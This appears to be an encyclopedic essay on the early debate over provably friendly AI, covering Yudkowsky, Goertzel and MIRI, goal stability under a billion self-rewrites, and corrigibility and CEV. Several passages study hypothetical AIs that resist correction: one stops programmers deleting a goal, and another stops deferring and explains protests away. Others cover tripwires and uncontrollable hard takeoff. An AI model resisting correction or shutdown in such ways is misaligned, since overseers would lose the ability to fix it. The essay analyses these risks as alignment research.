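# Formal design versus self-modifying approaches to building provably friendly AI

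## The two programmes and what each set out to prove

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that reliably acts for the good of humans and continues to do so as it becomes more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a small American non-profit called the Singularity Institute, wrote an early, nearly book-length treatment of the idea, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He asked for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" from any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world, including systems far beyond that point. He thought such an AI might quickly improve itself far past the human level, so he ruled out safeguards that depend on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since these would fail in the long run.

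"Provably friendly" AI requires more than a record of good behaviour, which is weak evidence about a machine that has since rewritten half of its program. Researchers looked for a stronger guarantee in two ways. In formal design, they specify an agent's goal and way of reasoning mathematically, and prove properties of the design before anyone switches the agent on. In the self-modifying approach, they build a system that is meant to rewrite itself, and its safety depends on a check that it applies to each rewrite.

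Both programmes, including formal design, expect an AI to modify itself, which here means making any change to its own program, including building a successor that replaces it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described the institute's main aim as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable under self-improvement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of successors with goals and other features very similar to their own. In formal design, the guarantee comes from a theorem about the design that researchers prove beforehand, whereas in a self-modifying architecture it comes from the check that the running system applies to each change.

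The two programmes are not always clearly distinct. The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. This check is built into the program, but the machine's inventor also argued for a theorem about what the check achieves. Yudkowsky and colleagues counted the machine among the toy systems from which their own research could start.

### Programs, specifications and proofs

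A formal system consists of a precise language, starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements in that language, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of the rules. A specification is a precise statement of what a program is supposed to do. Proving a program correct means deriving, from axioms about how the program runs, that it meets its specification.

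For example, a program might be meant to return the larger of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*. If *a* ≥ *b*, it returns *a*; otherwise it returns *b*. The specification requires that, for every *a* and *b*, the output *m* satisfies *m* ≥ *a* and *m* ≥ *b*, and that *m* equals *a* or *b*. The proof has two cases. If *a* ≥ *b*, the program returns *a*, which is at least as large as both inputs and is one of them. If not, then *b* > *a*, the program returns *b*, and the same conditions hold. This proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, which no run of tests could do. Without the requirement that *m* equals one of the inputs, a program that returns *a*² + *b*² would also meet the specification.

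A proof can be very hard to find, but a simple program can check it mechanically, line by line. *Provably safe systems* (2023) emphasises that cheap, reliable hardware can do this checking, and that the check is just as good when an untrusted AI wrote the proof. Some of the literature uses the word "proof" more loosely. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024), which examines how an AI's goals might stay stable or drift only moderately while it rewrites itself, applies fixed-point theorems to the problem but only sketches its proofs and does not claim full rigour.

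If the little program replaces itself, say with a faster version, the proof above doesn't cover the new code. One remedy is to analyse the program together with its routine for choosing replacements, and prove beforehand that every replacement it could install returns the larger number and will itself install only replacements that meet these same conditions. Another is to add a gate, a procedure that checks each candidate as it comes up and accepts or rejects it. A gate might require a proof, consult a part of the machine that never changes, or just run tests.

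An AI needs a much less tidy specification than "return the larger number". The usual mathematical substitute is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For a chess program, the numbers might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. An agent unsure what its actions will lead to can multiply each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome given a particular action, add the results, and take the action with the highest total.

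The Gödel machine, as its inventor Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007) described it in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, takes any utility function the user defines and searches for a proof that a rewrite of its own code will increase utility by that measure. *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber's original technical report, claims that such a rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine has first proved it would gain nothing by continuing to search for a different one. The rewrite is optimal only by the user's measure, which need not be benevolent, so a Gödel machine would be friendly only if its user had managed to write down a friendly function.

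Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that researchers can expect to prove things about a mind, despite its complexity, because they can choose which mind to build. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program carries out multiplication, but engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer who wants a bridge for 30-ton vehicles needs one bridge that she can say will hold, and doesn't need to be able to judge every possible structure. The analogy works for the first version of the AI, but a chip does not redesign itself. The AI will choose its later versions, so the theorem has to cover decisions that no engineer will review.

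### What Yudkowsky said the proof would cover

In March 2010 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who then called Yudkowsky his colleague at the institute, wrote a blog post about provably Friendly AI. Yudkowsky complained in the comments that Goertzel was arguing against "a bit of a strawman". Goertzel rewrote the passage to include the comment, so the revised post, *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), contains Yudkowsky's own short account of the theorem he wanted to prove.

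The theorem concerned only the AI's cognitive processes, because it covered only what happens inside the processor, a highly deterministic environment. It did not claim that the outcome in the physical universe would be good. Yudkowsky's rough version was that, given its beliefs, the AI will try to maximise a certain goal function, and that researchers can prove it will "preserve this entire property (including this clause)" whenever it rewrites itself.

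The words in brackets matter because without them, a proof might cover only the first machine and its successor. Both would pursue goal *G*, but the second could build a third machine with a different goal. Yudkowsky's version of goal preservation prevents this by making the property, *P*, refer to itself. A machine has *P* if it tries to maximise *G* given its beliefs, and if every machine it turns itself into also has *P*. If researchers prove that the first machine has *P*, it follows that every later machine in the chain has it too.

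The phrase "given its beliefs" limits what the property guarantees. A medical AI that wants its patient to recover, but wrongly believes that a poison is the cure, satisfies the property while it administers the poison. Yudkowsky and colleagues openly accepted such limits and illustrated them with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Inspecting Deep Blue could not establish that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but it might reveal that the computer searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. The researchers hoped for strong guarantees about what the agent is trying to do, including how it rewrites itself, but no guarantee that any particular tactic would succeed. If a tactic failed, they reasoned, the agent could correct its picture of the world and try something else.

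The theorem Yudkowsky described in 2010 concerned only the AI's internal workings, which made it a narrower target than the one he set in 2001. In 2001 he used "Friendly" for a set of external behaviours that a human would roughly call friendly, and said that the term implied no particular internal solution.

### Internal friendliness, physical friendliness and steady goals

Goertzel accepted the correction and named the two kinds of Friendliness it distinguished. An AI is internally Friendly if its computations are directed at the stated goal, given its beliefs, and physically Friendly if its effects on the world are in fact good. To show how much the two can differ, he imagined aliens who annihilate any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1000. An AI on such a planet could be internally Friendly, with a flawless proof, and still bring about the death of everyone there "through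 no fault of its own".

The distinction nearly disappears if the humans are uploads, simulated minds living in the same computer as the AI. Their welfare would then also be a fact about the computation, so a proof about the computation could in principle cover it. Goertzel raised this case but pointed out that somebody outside could still attack the computer.

The internal theorem would still be true on the doomed planet, but the alien example shows that a proof about a processor needs further premises about the world before anyone can conclude that people will be better off. Goertzel thought those premises should be stated openly, and he saw the internal proof mainly as a stepping stone to the physical one, which he expected to be harder. He returned to the point in an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, writing that people at the Singularity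 Institute rarely made clear what "provably" meant. He suggested it meant that mathematical arguments, combined with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable, would imply the AI's safety. He left open whether that party would be most scientists or the Singularity Institute itself.

Goertzel also distinguished choosing a good goal from keeping whatever goal one has. Three days after the exchange with Yudkowsky, in a post that led to *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), he called an intelligent system "steadfast" if it continues to pursue the same goals over a long period. Building a beneficial AI then means putting beneficialness into its goal system and making the system steadfast. Steadfastness alone does not make an AI friendly, because a steadfast AI with a terrible goal would keep pursuing it.

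Goertzel and the institute disagreed about how hard steadfastness is, partly because they had different machines in mind. Goertzel suspected that steadfastness would not be so difficult to prove if the designer kept some basic structure of the machine fixed rather than allowing unrestricted self-modification. That suspicion led to GOLEM, his design in which a fixed core supervises a self-modifying system. He called the idea a vague conjecture and conceded that the problem might be hard for a machine that can change every part of itself. He thought it would be harder to make a goal keep its original spirit as the world changes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, by contrast, wanted agents that judge whole successors, and they published their work on self-modification in a series titled "Open Problems in Friendly AI".

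### The people and their organisations

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and later writing mostly uses the new name. It did research and also ran conferences and a visiting fellows programme. Goertzel said in 2010 that its research group was doing no practical work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad, human-like abilities. Schmidhuber worked at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. He developed the Gödel machine as a general problem solver, outside MIRI's debate about friendliness.

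Goertzel had ties to both programmes for a while. He has a doctorate in mathematics and ran an AI company, Novamente LLC. In 2001, when he was chief technology officer of another firm, Webmind, he praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. In 2008 the institute and Novamente jointly funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI from software Novamente had developed. Its project page, *The Open Cognition Project*, lists both as founding sponsors and records that from January 2008 the institute funded one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt.

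Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute during this period. By his own account, he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog, and the link weakened after the institute's leadership passed from Tyler Emerson to Michael Vassar. He later gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. Still, his argument with Yudkowsky in March 2010 about what a proof of friendliness would prove was partly a dispute within the institute, which had funded the kind of system its own theorists distrusted.

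Two years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee the friendliness of an advanced AGI, and instead proposed ways to make it more likely. The institute had once funded Pitt's work on OpenCog.

Outsiders tended to contrast a pure approach with a messy one. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Kaj Sotala and a co-author (2013) described the institute's plan as developing a perfect theory and using it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built any AGI. Their example of a competitor was OpenCog, a big, messy system whose parts might combine in unanticipated ways. They expected teams willing to use imperfect methods to build AGI first, and wanted imperfect safety measures for those systems. Yudkowsky replied that this was a caricature and that he had never sought perfect safety. He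 said he demanded proof because a small risk of failure accumulates when a machine modifies itself a billion times.

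## The argument that every self-modification must be proved safe

In a January 2013 comment on Joshua Fox and Sotala's post about the institute's plan, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted proofs. He was concerned about "a conditionally independent chance of goal system warping on each self-modification".

An AI that improves itself far past the human level will probably rewrite itself very many times. Yudkowsky's figure was a billion. He then supposed that each rewrite has a "conditionally independent" chance of corrupting the goal, meaning that the chance remains even if every earlier rewrite went well.

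He also assumed that a corrupted goal stays corrupted. Suppose designers build an AI to cure diseases, and a faulty rewrite changes its goal to selling as much medicine as possible. The new version will judge later rewrites by how much medicine they help it sell, so it will consider returning to the old goal a mistake. If the fault is in the code that checks for faults, the AI might never notice it. On this assumption, one such failure at any point in the series of rewrites is enough to lose the original goal permanently.

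If this is right, an AI that rewrites itself often enough is almost certain to lose its goal unless the separate risk is removed from each rewrite. Yudkowsky thought this looked possible because the early rewrites take place inside a computer chip, where the same code with the same input gives the same result. He expanded on this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his June 2013 announcement of a draft of the tiling paper. An AI that tests each rewrite on a sample of problems runs a fresh risk of missing something every time. Risk doesn't accumulate this way with proofs, because if the axioms are true and every step follows the rules, the billionth theorem is as true as the first. The axioms may still be false, but that is a single risk shared by all the proofs.

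Yudkowsky suggested that something like mathematical proof might suit certain kinds of rewrites at some stages of an AI's development, especially rewrites of code that affects how the AI represents or interprets its goals. He did not ask for a proof of everything, and claimed only that an AI built without such exact methods was certain to fail.

### The arithmetic of a billion changes

If each rewrite independently corrupts the goal with probability *p*, the probability that *n* rewrites all leave it intact is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one corrupts it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a billion and *n* is a billion, the probability of corruption is about 63%.

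Yudkowsky wrote that the chances "sum to" about 1. That sum is the average number of failures to expect in a billion rewrites, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure is lower, at 63%, because some chains of a billion rewrites would contain two or three failures and others none.

The total is very sensitive to *p*:

| Risk per rewrite | Total risk after a billion rewrites |
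|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1% |

If an AI stops after a billion rewrites, a fixed risk of failure at each rewrite can be small enough that the AI will probably never fail. If it keeps rewriting itself forever, any fixed risk makes eventual failure certain. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, start from the same fact, that anything with a fixed chance of disappearing in each period of time will eventually disappear.

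The conclusion can change if each rewrite is less risky than the last. Suppose each rewrite has an independent chance of corrupting the goal, starting at 0.01 and halving each time to 0.005, 0.0025 and so on. The chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Even over infinitely many rewrites, that sum is 0.02, so the total risk stays at or below 2%.

The risk has to shrink fast enough, however. If the chances are 1/100, 1/200, 1/300, 1/400 and so on, their sum grows without limit, and the AI will eventually lose its goal. But "eventually" can be a long time here, because the total risk after a billion rewrites is only about 19%. (*Can* an automatic gate keep its total risk finite while it accepts useful changes forever? *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) addresses that question with a theorem.)

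The risk might shrink with each rewrite if the AI used part of its growing computing power to check each one more carefully than the last. It would have to be built to do so, since an AI could also accept a fixed risk of one in ten billion and use the computing power for something else. Outside help could lower the risk too, but only if it arrived while the AI was still rewriting itself.

### Failures that come together, and failures that get repaired

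The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that every rewrite passes through the same gate, which has a 1% chance of a serious flaw and otherwise works perfectly. The total risk is then at most 1%, however many times the AI rewrites itself. If each rewrite had a separate 1% chance of failure, the total risk after a thousand rewrites would be above 99.99%.

When failures would come from a shared flaw, a clean record is some evidence that the gate is sound. A thousand clean rewrites are excellent evidence against a flaw that lets through one corrupting rewrite in every hundred, but almost no evidence against one that lets through one in a hundred million. Over a billion rewrites, that rarer flaw would still almost certainly ruin the goal. This makes it hard to learn from experience that a gate is safe. Yudkowsky's proposal can be seen as a way of making failures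 correlated, because a mistake in the axioms would be a single flaw shared by all the proofs.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in AI, argued in 2013 that mathematical logic was not the only way to get this effect. He suggested using a martingale, a tool from probability theory. Suppose an AI's condition is scored from 0 to 1, where 0 means an irreversible catastrophe, and at every step the expected next score is at least as high as the current one. An AI that starts at 0.99 then has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, however many steps it takes. Its expected score never drops below 0.99, and since no score can be higher than 1, the probability of a score above 0 must be at least 0.99.

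Benja Fallenstein, who was working with MIRI on the logic of self-modification, had spelled out this version of the idea and thought that it mostly restated the problem, because it describes a safe chain of rewrites without explaining how to get one. Steinhardt answered that a restatement can suggest methods, such as having an AI accept a risk only when it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks by at least as much. Yudkowsky said he didn't see where the statistical guarantees would come from, since a test result may no longer hold once the AI's circumstances change. Steinhardt pointed out that not all statistical tests assume unchanging circumstances, but he did not produce one that would provide the guarantees. The martingale shows that lasting safety doesn't mathematically require a proof of each rewrite, but it doesn't provide a working alternative.

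Error correction undermines a different premise of the argument, that a corrupted goal stays corrupted. Suppose an AI stores three copies of its goal and, after each rewrite, restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. It then loses its goal only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same rewrite. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corruption per rewrite, the chance of this is about three in a billion billion. Over a billion rewrites, the total risk is about three in a billion, compared with 63% for a single copy.

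In a related result, Sandberg and Armstrong proved that a being that makes more and more copies of itself can have a non-zero chance of surviving forever, even if the number of copies grows only logarithmically with time. Suppose each copy has a one-in-ten chance of vanishing in any period, and the survivors replace whatever was lost. With two copies in period 10, four in period 100 and eighteen in period one billion, the risk of losing every copy in period *t* is about 1/*t*². Those risks have a finite sum, so the chance of surviving forever can stay above zero.

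Both calculations assume that the copies fail independently. That is reasonable for random damage to a memory chip, but less so for self-modification, where one mistaken rewrite could change all three copies of the goal or the code that compares them. A critic of Yudkowsky's comment thought he was wrong to assume that a bug would survive a billion rewrites, since the fourth or tenth version of the AI might find and fix it. This could well happen with an ordinary bug, but a bug in how the AI decides which changes count as improvements would be harder to catch, because the AI would use the faulty code to look for the fault.

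Yudkowsky was also sceptical of repairs by humans. He accepted that designers could add tripwires, code that detects a warning sign and halts the AI. But the AI would have to keep the tripwire through its own rewrites, so its goals would have to rank being halted and examined above carrying on. He considered this a hard open problem. He thought the real use of a tripwire was to show researchers early that their whole approach was unsafe, so they could abandon it. He expected disaster if they patched the AI and restarted it instead.

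The formula is not in dispute, but the argument needs several things to be true of real machines. The number of rewrites that could affect the goal must be very large. The risk of each rewrite, given that the earlier ones went well, must not fall quickly. Neither the AI nor anyone else must be able to repair a corrupted goal, and the whole process must finish before people can stop it. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect these conditions but did not prove them, and in 2013 there was no self-improving AI on which anyone could measure *p* or *n*. The condition that people would be too slow was also central to an older disagreement between Goertzel and the institute.

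### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In his October 2010 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the view that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Commenters on his blog who held this view had told him they hoped his OpenCog work would fail. He could not find a clear argument for the view in print, so he put one together from four premises and explained why he didn't accept it.

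The argument begins with the premise that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, although he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. Later, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a published debate with the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, he called the premise irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build a mind with goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like structure, then raise it carefully and make it part of society.

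That answer leads to the premise that human values are complex and fragile. If they are, an AGI with *roughly* human values may soon drift until it has no respect for human values at all. Goertzel doubted the premise. He argued that human values have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms, which suggests that they are fairly robust. This evidence is weaker than he made it sound, because all those changes took place in human brains, which evolve slowly and can't rewrite themselves.

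The third ingredient is a hard takeoff, in which an AGI improves itself so quickly that people have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel agreed that this was possible and said he couldn't estimate the odds. He thought it very unlikely before some AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual, which would give researchers time to study less capable systems first.

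Finally, the argument assumes that a hard takeoff from an unproved design is highly likely to produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist. Goertzel said he had no strong sense of this probability. It would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify by experimenting with early systems, such as "artificial toddlers" and robot maids. Yudkowsky's accumulating-risk argument, which he published more than two years later, is an argument for this premise, since it gives a reason why even a well-meant design would go wrong if nobody had proved that its goal would last.

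Goertzel also doubted that provable safety was achievable, because human goals are vague and physicists revise their theories. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He concluded that researchers should build early AGIs, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and decide what to do next once they knew more. Anyone who accepts the Scary Idea must reject this plan, because one of the early systems might take off during the experiments.

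By 2012 Goertzel was asking the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied that the idea was a common view at the institute, but conceded that nobody had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough. He planned to work through the arguments and write up whatever he still believed.

A reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel gave what they considered a simple version of the argument in the comments. In this version, a hard takeoff soon makes the AI immensely powerful, and its goals become fixed once it understands its own workings. If those goals leave out anything important to humans, the results are horrible, and the AI won't arrive at human values unless somebody programs them in precisely. Another commenter objected that no impressive technical argument supported the last two steps.

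In this version, the AI keeps a goal that was wrong from the start, whereas in Yudkowsky's accumulating-risk argument it starts with the right goal and loses it. A proof of goal preservation would protect only against losing the right goal.

### A 40% chance of 40% safety

Fox and Sotala preferred a 40% chance of achieving a 40% promise of safety to a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety. Multiplying the numbers gives 16% for the imperfect method and 10% for the perfect one. The figures were only illustrative, but they show why a less safe method can be the better choice if it is much more likely to be ready in time.

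Fox and Sotala had other reasons to work on heuristic systems, which rely on rules of thumb and experiment rather than the theorems of formal design. A proof of friendliness might contain an error, and programmers would have to make compromises when turning the theory into a working machine, so the finished AI would need some of the same imperfect safeguards as a heuristic one. If takeoff were slow, early heuristic AGIs might help with safety research. Fox and Sotala also distrusted confident predictions of disaster, and joked that an intuitive estimate of "99%" really means "70%".

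They conceded that if a hard takeoff was certain to follow soon after the first AGI, researchers should pursue a provably friendly design even with little chance of success. But they didn't think anyone knew that a hard takeoff would come that soon.

Yudkowsky replied that the 40% was an illusion. He had seen many safety ideas that their inventors might have given a 40% chance of working, and he was sure the real chance was zero. He argued that people who are content with 40% never examine a design closely enough to discover that their 60% chance of doom is really close to 100%. He advised them to pick a small part of the problem and look for a solution they could *know* was a solution.

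By the formula for total risk, an AI would need a risk of about 0.9 in a billion per rewrite to have a 40% chance of keeping its goal through a billion independent rewrites. No one would expect a rough rule of thumb to be that reliable. On these assumptions, "40% safety" would be an extraordinary engineering achievement, and someone who offers it casually has probably not considered how risk accumulates over a billion rewrites.

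But the result depends heavily on the assumption of a billion rewrites. If people could stop the AI and inspect it thoroughly after a thousand rewrites, a risk of about one in 1,100 per rewrite would give the same 40%. Fox and Sotala were mainly interested in the period before any runaway improvement, when such inspections might still be possible. Yudkowsky's reply is convincing for an AI whose runaway improvement has already begun, a case they had largely granted him, but it is much less convincing for the slower period they were asking about.

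A cryptography research assistant who took Yudkowsky's side in the discussion said that a student had tried to implement a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal and discovered that it was false. The story supports Fox and Sotala's point that published proofs can be wrong. But it also helps Yudkowsky's side, because an error in one theorem about the AI's design is a single risk that doesn't grow with every rewrite.

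### Could careful reasoning do without proof?

Even if each rewrite must be extremely reliable, it may not need a formal proof. Steinhardt and Fallenstein debated this later in 2013. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own and others' behaviour fairly well without proving anything, and asked why an AI should be so different. He added that an agent that broke down after one wrong prediction wouldn't last long anyway.

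Fallenstein answered with a thought experiment in which a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a detailed computer simulation of his brain, wants to become superintelligent while keeping its values. It considers billions of mostly small changes to itself and uses careful human reasoning to decide which are safe. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would stop working or end up with very different values, unless it realised how much confidence each change required and refused to make most of them. The only way Fallenstein knew for a human to reach that confidence was to use formally verified proofs.

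The thought experiment shows a difference between everyday predictions and self-modification. Being right on average is good enough when people predict how they will behave at a party, because a mistake affects only one evening. But if they misjudge a change to the way they make decisions, the mistake affects every later decision, including decisions about further changes.

Not all changes are equally dangerous, however. Another participant in the discussion imagined an AI that bakes cakes inside a box that also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a noticeable chance of pressing the button. The AI proposes replacing a slow routine for sorting lists with a faster one. The module seems to have no reason to veto this change, since both routines produce the same sorted list. Rewriting the safety module itself would be more dangerous. If most rewrites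 are like the sorting routine, the number that threaten the goal could be far below a billion.

Steinhardt also suggested that the AI, like an engineer choosing a design, could restrict itself to replacements it can check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every move between groups that a new decision routine might cause. A computer can check a finite list completely. The list may include moves that never happen, but this only makes the check more cautious. Steinhardt said that engineers had used such techniques with great success on fairly complex systems.

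Fallenstein agreed that an AI should accept only replacements that it can prove safe, and said that MIRI's research began there. But the first AI can't examine the millionth version in detail, because a much more intelligent machine will design it on principles that the first AI doesn't understand. The first AI therefore needs a general reason to trust whatever its successors prove, and a theorem of logic makes that trust hard to justify. Steinhardt thought this argument too abstract, and complained that MIRI had no concrete example of a system that ran into the problem. Fallenstein could offer simplified models but no realistic AGI, because nobody knew how to write one.

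Steinhardt and Fallenstein eventually found that they disagreed about whether some way of reasoning, closer to human thought than to formal logic, would be safe enough for an AI to use when modifying itself. Steinhardt thought there probably was one. Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely, and wondered how anyone would find it. Yudkowsky had also left some room for it, since he thought the eventual solution might not use theorems, as long as it shared their property of not adding a new risk at every step. Neither Steinhardt nor Fallenstein could show whether such reasoning exists.

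## Stating the goal, and what a proof about a program says about the world

A method that kept an AI's goal intact through a billion rewrites would make matters worse if the goal were wrong, because whatever stopped the goal from drifting would also stop anyone from correcting it. Yudkowsky's list of ways to wipe out the human species, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), includes building an AI that improves itself by near-certain deduction and keeps a fixed target, without understanding targets well enough to choose one that does what the programmer thinks it does. An AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI whose target is a reward button, which users press when pleased, might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward.

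Yudkowsky also ranked the difficulties. He thought keeping a well-specified target stable in a self-modifying system was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and designing a framework for targets that doesn't kill everyone was hardest. He soon changed his mind about the first, since by 2013 he and Herreshoff were publishing stability under self-modification as an open problem. But the ranking explains why his early work is mostly about what the goal should be and how to correct it.

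### A goal that the AI treats as a guess

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed an AI that expects its own goal to contain mistakes. He first explained why an ordinary goal system resists correction. Suppose an AI is certain that its three goals are right, and its programmers want to delete one. If the AI lets them, its future self will work for only the other two. That future is worse by the AI's current goals, so it stops the programmers, even if it has no survival instinct or resentment.

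Subgoals don't cause this trouble. An AI that takes a road to reach the hospital will drop that plan when it learns that a bridge on the way is out. Yudkowsky wanted top-level goals to be revisable in the same way, as hypotheses about what Friendliness is. The programmers' statements would then count as evidence, because the programmers know, imperfectly, what they meant.

He illustrated this with 100,000 possible worlds in which the AI is considering some action X. X is Friendly in 90,000 of them, and there the programmer approves of X in 72,000, says nothing in 17,991 and objects by mistake in 9. If we assume that the programmer also objects in 9,000 of the 10,000 worlds where X is unFriendly, an objection occurs in 9,009 worlds, and X is Friendly in only 9 of those. An objection therefore lowers the AI's confidence that X is Friendly from 90% to about 0.1%. The AI can work this out in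 advance, which gives it a reason to leave the programmers free to object.

Yudkowsky warned that labeling a number a "probability" doesn't make an AI treat it as one. If a programmer gives each goal a number that certain signals can change, the AI may just have goals of different strengths, and it will then try to control the signals. The numbers behave like probabilities only if the AI treats them as estimates of something outside itself.

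He extended the idea to the AI's design. Under what he called causal validity semantics, the AI treats its own code as the result of its programmers' intentions and looks for places where the code doesn't match them. The programmers could even tell it that causal validity semantics was a mistake, and ideally it would remove that too.

For this to work, there must be some fact that the AI's guesses are about. Yudkowsky divided a person into traits that nearly all humans share, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and an individual personality. He wanted to base Friendliness on the first two, taken across all of humanity, so that it wouldn't depend on who the programmers were. He expected selfish wishes to cancel out, since each favours a different person, and shared wishes such as altruism to add up. But the AI would have to decide which traits count as good using principles it absorbed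 from its programmers and then cleaned up. He gave no formula for cleaning them up, and he called his conclusion about that process "very tentative".

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected that the design recommendations of the Singularity Institute (SIAI) relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. Only a superintelligence could know most humans well enough to apply the definition of Friendliness, so until the AI became one, it would learn from values that its programmers chose. Hibbard expected those programmers to work for rich corporations and governments, which would settle whatever was left undefined to suit themselves, and he wanted a public movement to force regulation on them. Yudkowsky had expected any regulations from Congress to be unworkable, and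 trusted that the most advanced projects would attract the researchers best able to handle the problem.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains another weakness of treating the goal as a guess. Suppose an AI lets people shut it down because they know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. It would do even better to learn this by observing them, and once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. That is harmless if it learned correctly, but if its designers told it to treat clicks as evidence of what people value, it may become confident of the wrong answer. When people then protest, it will already have predicted the protest and explained it away. So even with a correctable goal, someone must correctly state what counts as evidence about it.

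Yudkowsky himself gave up much of the theory. In 2004 he wrote that his younger self hadn't got it right on the first try, "not even close", although he could see the foundations of his newer proposal in it. In a later forum thread, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, one commenter said he insisted that the 2001 document was obsolete, and another said the 2004 proposal had largely replaced it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

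The newer proposal starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind applies this idea to everybody. Yudkowsky described it as what people would wish for if they knew more, could think more quickly, had become more like the people they hope to be, and had grown up further together. An AI would predict these wishes and act where they agree.

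The prediction can go wrong in several ways, so Yudkowsky named three quantities for the AI to track. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred will refuse a banana if he has one and complain if he doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. As these grow, the AI should become reluctant to do things on Fred's behalf, but it should be much less reluctant to prevent things. In Yudkowsky's example, our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

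Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. If humanity's wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, a young Friendly AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning that it would find out what code humanity would want to run and, if necessary, replace itself with that code. The programmers therefore need only a definition good enough to lead to a better one. This is attractive, but it makes the starting point very important, and Yudkowsky admitted that different satisfactory definitions might settle into different final ones. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying that where an extrapolation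 has several possible endpoints, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them. That helps with endpoints the AI can see from its starting definition, but it doesn't help the programmers choose that definition.

The proposal specifies fairly exactly its inputs and which idealisations to apply, but not the procedure that turns a brain into a volition. Yudkowsky called that procedure "something complicated" and pointed out that the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" could also be given to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving leaves. He described spread, muddle and distance as ad hoc. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs didn't belong in the initial dynamic, because a system that requires compromise makes compromise hard to get rid of. At this stage nobody could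 prove a theorem about an AI's pursuit of CEV, because CEV had no mathematical definition.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought that CEV improved on the earlier guidelines but doubted that the extrapolation would converge. He argued that a prediction of humanity's future is a probability distribution over many futures, and there may be no single volition that fits them all. If the AI then declined to act, nothing would stop somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method. He also asked what values would guide the AI while it was learning to predict people, since he thought such learning needs some form of reward.

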